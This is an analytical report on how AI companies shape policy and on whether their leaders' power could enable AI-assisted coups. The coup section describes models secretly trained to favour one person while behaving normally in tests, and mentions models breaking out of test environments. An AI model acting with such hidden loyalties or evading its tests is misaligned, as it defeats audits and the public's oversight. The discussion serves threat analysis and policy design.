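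Company comments contained fewer citations than comments from any other group except individuals. Among comments of the same length, a typical company comment contained about four. The table compares the other groups with that figure.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a company |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
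| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Companies cited mostly websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did, and trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often. Companies may be describing their own experience and leaving the legal argument to their associations.

About half of company comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Tran and colleagues had expected companies to cite themselves unusually often. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for more than half of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were companies. When companies cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 percent for universities.

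The study concludes that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. This is persuasive if capture means overwhelming officials with citations, but the study does not count unpublished test results as evidence if a developer includes them in a comment without a source. The company group also includes any business that commented, so the averages may not describe OpenAI or Google.

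The researchers did not look at whether any agency changed its mind, partly because many of the requests never led to a rule. In the earlier work they summarise, on other subjects, the first studies of comments found little sign that business had more influence than anyone else, but later studies with better data found that it did. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. They often cited comments from wealthy organisations to reject them, apparently to protect the rule in court. An agency's reply to a company is therefore poor evidence that the company persuaded it.

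### Money for research

Companies can also influence policy through the experts whom officials consult. Academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can afford, and companies pay for laboratories, professorships and conferences. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a study cited in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for or received money from big technology companies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees once asked a small group of academics, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, and a large share had.

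The academics needn't have sold their opinions, because companies can simply support people who already agree with them, as the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues. These people may all be sincere, but they will have more students, computing power and invitations to testify than academics whom companies don't support. Sponsorship hasn't silenced critics. Birhane and colleagues complain that technology companies sponsor two leading conferences on AI and society, but those conferences published their study and the one by Wei and colleagues.

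Failing to disclose these ties is harder to defend. In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own, but they didn't name those authors or the companies.

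One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the start-up World Labs, who later helped lead the expert group behind SB 53. People in the field knew about the ties, and the article also supported incident reporting and a registry, which a company trying to avoid all oversight would be unlikely to want. But a legislative aide could easily have read the article as the view of 17 academics with no stake in the outcome.

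### Safety science as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use safety research to steer regulation towards voluntary standards. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and efforts to shape future law. Training a model on artificial data would be an example of avoidance, since privacy law may not cover data that does not describe real people.

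Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety policies, in which particular results trigger particular precautions. They also say that the science of testing is too young for detailed legislation. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, as did Amodei in Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047. Governments then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary policies look more credible. Yew and Judge compare this to fighting a wildfire by burning the ground ahead of it.

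The two claims can both be true, because a test may be good enough for a company to use as a warning sign but not good enough for a legislature to write into law for ten years. Yew and Judge accept that the tools may protect people, and they do not try to prove that companies are insincere. Anthropic's later conduct counts against a purely cynical reading. By 2026 the company wanted governments to be able to block a model, whereas a company that used immature science only as an excuse would have had good reason to keep using that excuse.

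Casper and colleagues have a better answer to the argument that the science is too immature for regulation. They point out that tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more evidence, and that AI companies hold much of the missing evidence about AI. A government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get that proof. Uncertainty is a good reason to delay rules that fix a particular test, but not rules that require companies to document and report what they find. Casper and colleagues also warn against assuming that everyone who asks for evidence is working for the industry, because these people disagree about much else.

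### Who pays for government staff

Congress has few technical experts, and outside organisations pay for some of the staff who provide this expertise. Google and Microsoft have helped fund fellows who work on AI in congressional offices. A former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because the fellows favour the industry, or because they notice when a bill won't work.

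People who want stricter rules have faced the same accusation. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said this network directed Washington's attention to human extinction and away from harms such as discrimination. They also said it favoured licences, which could protect leading developers from competition. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of those developers.

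Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies. The offices that take its fellows choose them and direct their work. Congress never passed a licensing law, so if the network wanted one, it failed. But a fellow can still affect which experts an office invites and which risks a draft bill mentions. The concern is the same whether the money comes from Google or a foundation, and an office that accepts such help should at least tell the public who pays for it.

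Studies of influence also have funders. Wei and colleagues thank unnamed "RAND supporters" for gifts to the research institute where Wei was a fellow. Birhane and colleagues' laboratory lists the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate among its funders.

### Would the policy have been different?

The interviews and the news articles both suggest that companies influence policy mainly by affecting how officials understand AI, and less through donations or threats. The two studies are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Birhane and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' paper to develop their categories, and both teams relied on press reports about some of the same events, such as Cédric O's work for Mistral. The comments study fits this conclusion less well, because it found that companies did not supply more evidence than others in the one official channel open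 to everyone.

None of these methods can show that a policy would have been different without the companies. Spending records measure effort, interviews collect informed opinions, coded articles record what reporters noticed, and citation counts describe what people sent. Dated drafts, like the ones TIME used to compare OpenAI's requests with the AI Act, are more informative, but they still need a comparison case. Researchers could check whether agencies adopt specific requests from developers more often than similar requests from universities. They could also compare congressional offices that received a company-funded fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one.

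Such comparisons work best for amendments, because there are versions of the text from before and after the change. They would miss agenda-setting, the channel that experts named most often.

### Proposed remedies

Wei and colleagues put most weight on expertise that does not depend on companies. They recommend better funding for technical staff in government and civil society, public computing power for universities, and independent money for research and auditing. They also want other groups to take part before officials write the first draft, while the framing of the law is still open. These measures would address agenda-setting and control of information more directly than another disclosure requirement would. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency rules were enough, and one expected a requirement to disclose lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly.

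Birhane and colleagues are less confident that governments will reform themselves, because they think officials are often complicit. Drawing on campaigns against tobacco, oil and drug companies, they recommend strategic lawsuits, investigative journalism, independent audits and labour organising. They also favour declarations of conflicts of interest in rule-making and academic publishing. Disclosure would take little effort, and it would have prevented the problem with the 2024 article.

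Stricter limits have drawbacks. Wei and colleagues warn that rules against moving between industry and government can deprive agencies of people who understand the technology. A ban on outside funding for congressional fellows would do the same to Congress unless it paid for replacements. Offices that lost their only technical adviser would probably ask the companies' lobbyists to explain bills to them.

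## Could company leaders' power become a catastrophic risk?

Lobbying and campaign spending may change what a government does, but they leave the government in charge. Some researchers fear that AI could let a few people take control of a country outright. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought. They worry about heads of state and senior officials as well as the leaders of AI companies.

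### The argument

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In general terms, the argument that AI could make coups easier has four premises:

1. Seizing and keeping power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials.
2. AI could become capable enough to replace most of those people.
3. A few leaders of companies or governments could control the best AI systems before anyone else has comparable ones.
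4. Those leaders could make the systems loyal to them personally.

If all four are true, a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

The August 1991 coup in Moscow supports the claim that coups need cooperation. Its leaders included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but it collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, when employees threatened to leave and the company could not run without its researchers. If AI could have done the researchers' work, the threat would have meant little. Those employees used their leverage to bring a leader back, but employees could also use it to refuse a leader's orders.

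Davidson and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could become loyal to one person. An organisation might openly instruct its systems to obey whoever leads it, without telling them to refuse illegal orders. Or a developer might secretly train a system to favour one person while behaving normally in tests. The public could at least object to an open instruction, but a government that bought a system with a hidden loyalty would not know about it.

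Three of the argument's premises are only possibilities, and it fails if any of them is false. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a one-in-two chance that AI will become able to replace soldiers and officials. If it does, the sceptic sees a one-in-two chance that a few leaders will get well ahead of everyone else, and if they do, a one-in-two chance that they will be able to make their systems loyal to them. The chance of all three is one in eight, and the chance of a successful coup is lower, because a leader would also have to attempt one and not be stopped. These figures are invented, but they show that a person can doubt every step and still think the risk justifies some precautions, since a successful coup might be impossible to reverse.

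Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar has since warned that slower changes could be just as dangerous, such as growing economic inequality and AI making it harder for people to understand what is going on. Nobody would have to break the law, so there might be no obvious moment at which soldiers or judges should refuse to cooperate.

### Where influence over policy comes in

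Rules that require audits and incident reports and protect whistleblowers would make it harder for a leader to get far ahead in secret or to build systems with hidden loyalties. A leader who can weaken or delay such rules can therefore remove a check that might prevent a seizure of power.

Companies have shown they can weaken these rules. To satisfy SB 53's opponents, including industry groups, California's legislators dropped independent audits and kept companies' assessments of the models they use internally out of public view. Those models matter most for this argument because a company's leader can use them long before anyone outside knows what they can do. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted, relies on oversight by company boards, including boards that a single leader controls.

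The rest of the link is conjecture. There is no evidence that any leader opposed a rule in order to seize power, and the cost of compliance and the wish to keep secrets from competitors are enough to explain the opposition. The rules also might not have prevented a seizure of power. An auditor checking whether a model could help make a biological weapon would not necessarily look for a hidden loyalty, and SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk would not clearly cover a quiet transfer of power.

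Delay could matter more here than in ordinary regulation. If one company gets far ahead for only a year or two, a law that takes effect three years late will miss the whole period. This argument also assumes that a company will get that far ahead.

### What leaders say about their own power

Some of the people who hold this power say they are uneasy about it. In February 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few AI companies were gaining. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading them (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

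He had gone further in January, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). After discussing authoritarian governments, he named AI companies as the "next tier of risk", in a passage quoted by Axios. He pointed out that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He wrote that a company could use its products to "brainwash" these people, and that the governance of AI companies deserved a lot of scrutiny. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI at all, but preferred joint governance to control by the government alone.

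Altman has expressed a similar worry. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say. He thought fear of losing control of AI could lead to this, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reported that the following month Altman named concentration of power and losing control of the technology as the two main dangers that could derail AI.

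Private emails between OpenAI's founders show that they saw the danger in each other's control more quickly than in their own, and Altman's remarks to Senra fit that pattern. Amodei's remarks are harder to dismiss because he included companies like his own. He also said that warning about risks was "not in our commercial interest", but this is only partly convincing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to make AI companies compete on safety, and a company that does so can benefit from being candid about danger.

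Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge would reduce their fortunes but not necessarily their voting control.

### Do these statements bind anyone?

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed within hours. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", though no law required either company to keep its commitment.

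Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) lists principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators based inside the companies. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed a different limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

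VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei himself conceded that promises are weak: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Anthropic postponed some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. This is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because a delay costs money and lets competitors catch up. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time. Company leaders can also change their minds, as Altman did about prior approval between 2023 and 2025. A public promise is useful mainly because employees, journalists and legislators can quote it when a company breaks it.

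Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. This is a good objection to letting companies set their own pace, but it is less convincing against Amodei's November proposals, which would let officials stop him from training a model.

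### How well do the premises hold up?

Close competition makes it harder for any leader to control the best systems alone. The top developer by revenue has already changed, and the computing power of the five largest American developers differed by less than a factor of three at the end of 2025. Altman and Brockman wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They have a point, since a rival company with a similar model could help a government resist an attempted coup.

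However, revenue and released products don't show how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If companies keep more of their best models to themselves, one could gain a large lead without outsiders noticing, especially if each model helps build the next. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would slow that process.

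Governments can also stop a company by force, because they have police, courts and armies and AI companies don't. In 2026 American officials delayed the release of new models, subpoenaed two developers and shut one of them out of Pentagon systems. An executive acting alone would almost certainly fail to seize power with the AI of 2026. But if the executive worked with officials, or if officials took over a company's systems for their own purposes, the government's coercive power would make a coup easier.

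Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a leader can keep exclusive access to an ability. The best ones are Chinese and were some months behind the leading American models in late 2026, although Wheatley wrote in August that they had already caught up. A lead of a few months is more likely to be enough for someone to seize power when AI is improving quickly. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the computing power to run it at scale. Replacing the staff of an army or a ministry would require running a great many copies at once, and a few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

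A deeper objection is that replacing people with AI may be slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal without becoming independent actors.

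Their view makes a sudden coup less plausible. Even with a capable model, an army has to buy and test equipment, rewrite its rules and persuade commanders to rely on AI before handing over its work, and many people would have the chance to object. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi likewise deny that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a leader would still need officials, who can refuse. AI's current limits may also leave more time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones.

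Institutions don't always move slowly, though. Hegseth's order on the Pentagon's AI contracts shows that a determined leader can try to remove limits quickly. A developer can also adopt its own models without waiting for a ministry's buying process. If slow, independent institutions protect a country, influence over them becomes more important. Kapoor and colleagues also say that institutions need serious reform.

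Developers' poor control over their own systems is another obstacle to a coup. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A leader whose models sometimes break out of test environments could hardly count on their personal loyalty. But this lack of understanding would also make it harder for an auditor to find a hidden loyalty. Better control would help leaders make their systems safe, but it would also help them make those systems loyal to themselves.

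These objections make a coup by a company leader look unlikely in the near future. But most of them depend on conditions that could change and are therefore worth protecting, such as a small gap between developers or a law that reserves certain decisions for people.

### Few developers or many?

A government that wants to limit the power of AI companies has to decide how many of them it would like. With only a few developers, regulators have fewer companies to inspect, as Altman told the Senate in 2023 and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also says. The companies can also more easily agree to slow down, and they should feel less pressure to release a model before it is ready. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse.

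But the fewer developers there are, the more easily one person could dominate. At the extreme, a country might merge all its advanced AI work into a single project. That would end the race between its developers and give whoever ran the project the exclusive control that Davidson and colleagues fear.

If there were more AI developers, people would have alternatives to any one company's models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* discusses a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen a model's answers when users appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. The essay's main complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make. Such a decision would matter much less if researchers had many equally good models to choose from.

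Having more developers also creates more ways for something to go wrong. If each developer had a 1 percent chance each year of letting a dangerous model fall into the wrong hands, and these accidents were independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be about 3 percent with three developers and about 26 percent with thirty. If a model could help its user make a biological weapon, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful company. Open-weight models make this harder to manage because their release is irreversible.

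The AI market in 2026 has some of the disadvantages of both competition and concentration. There are enough leading developers to race one another, but few enough that each is very powerful. Karpf calls a race among "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" a recipe for the worst outcomes.

A country could have only a few companies training the best models and still let many organisations use and inspect them. For example, it could have three developers and let thirty independent bodies examine their systems. The dilemma would remain, because each additional organisation with access might leak, but the country would have more options than choosing between few developers and many.

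### Remedies and their costs

| Proposal | How it could limit a leader's power | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Make a secret lead or hidden loyalty harder to conceal | More people with access to secrets, and fixed costs that start-ups may struggle to pay |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets employees report what auditors miss | Some reports will be mistaken or expose sensitive information |
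| Shared access to the best models | Gives governments, researchers and other companies similar abilities | More opportunities for theft and misuse |
| Public research capacity | Lets scientists do advanced work without joining a company | Very expensive, and still unlikely to match the largest developers |
| Private governance bodies | Outsiders check a whole company, but no single regulator controls them all | Victims of some kinds of misuse lose the right to sue the developer |

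Davidson and colleagues recommend audits that look specifically for secret loyalties. Amodei and Altman also support audits, but David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses building small custom models cannot. Exempting small developers would address much of this objection. It would leave a gap for other dangers, because people can customise a downloaded model until few safeguards remain. That gap would matter less for preventing coups, since that danger comes from exclusive control of the most capable models.

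Protecting whistleblowers is relatively easy, and SB 53 already provides some protection. That protection will lose some of its value if AI replaces the large research teams that companies still need, because a model loyal to its company's leader will not report that leader.

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share their best systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that objects to a use of its model, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

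*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power and advanced models. The essay compares this to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open for anyone to build on. The comparison is imperfect because a protocol costs little to copy, whereas training a leading model costs billions of dollars. The essay acknowledges that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but suggests that scarcity might encourage researchers to find methods the companies have overlooked. A commons could not prevent a company from getting ahead, but it could train people who understand the technology well enough to inspect it and do not depend on that company for a job.

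Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. A developer that met a body's standard of care would be protected from civil lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, so a developer might look for the most lenient one. Ball's safeguards against this race to the bottom include government oversight of the bodies.

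One clear advantage of Ball's plan for preventing a seizure of power is that it would apply to the whole company, including models the public never sees, while most AI laws concentrate on particular models. The plan's legal protection would cover misuse by customers but not by the company's own leader. But the plan is voluntary, so a leader with something to hide could stay out of it.

Amodei's proposal to let the government block training or releases would bind every developer in the country. Officials could also use this power against companies they dislike, which is a real concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Having independent experts make the initial decision and a court quickly review it would make abuse harder, but might slow the government down in an emergency.
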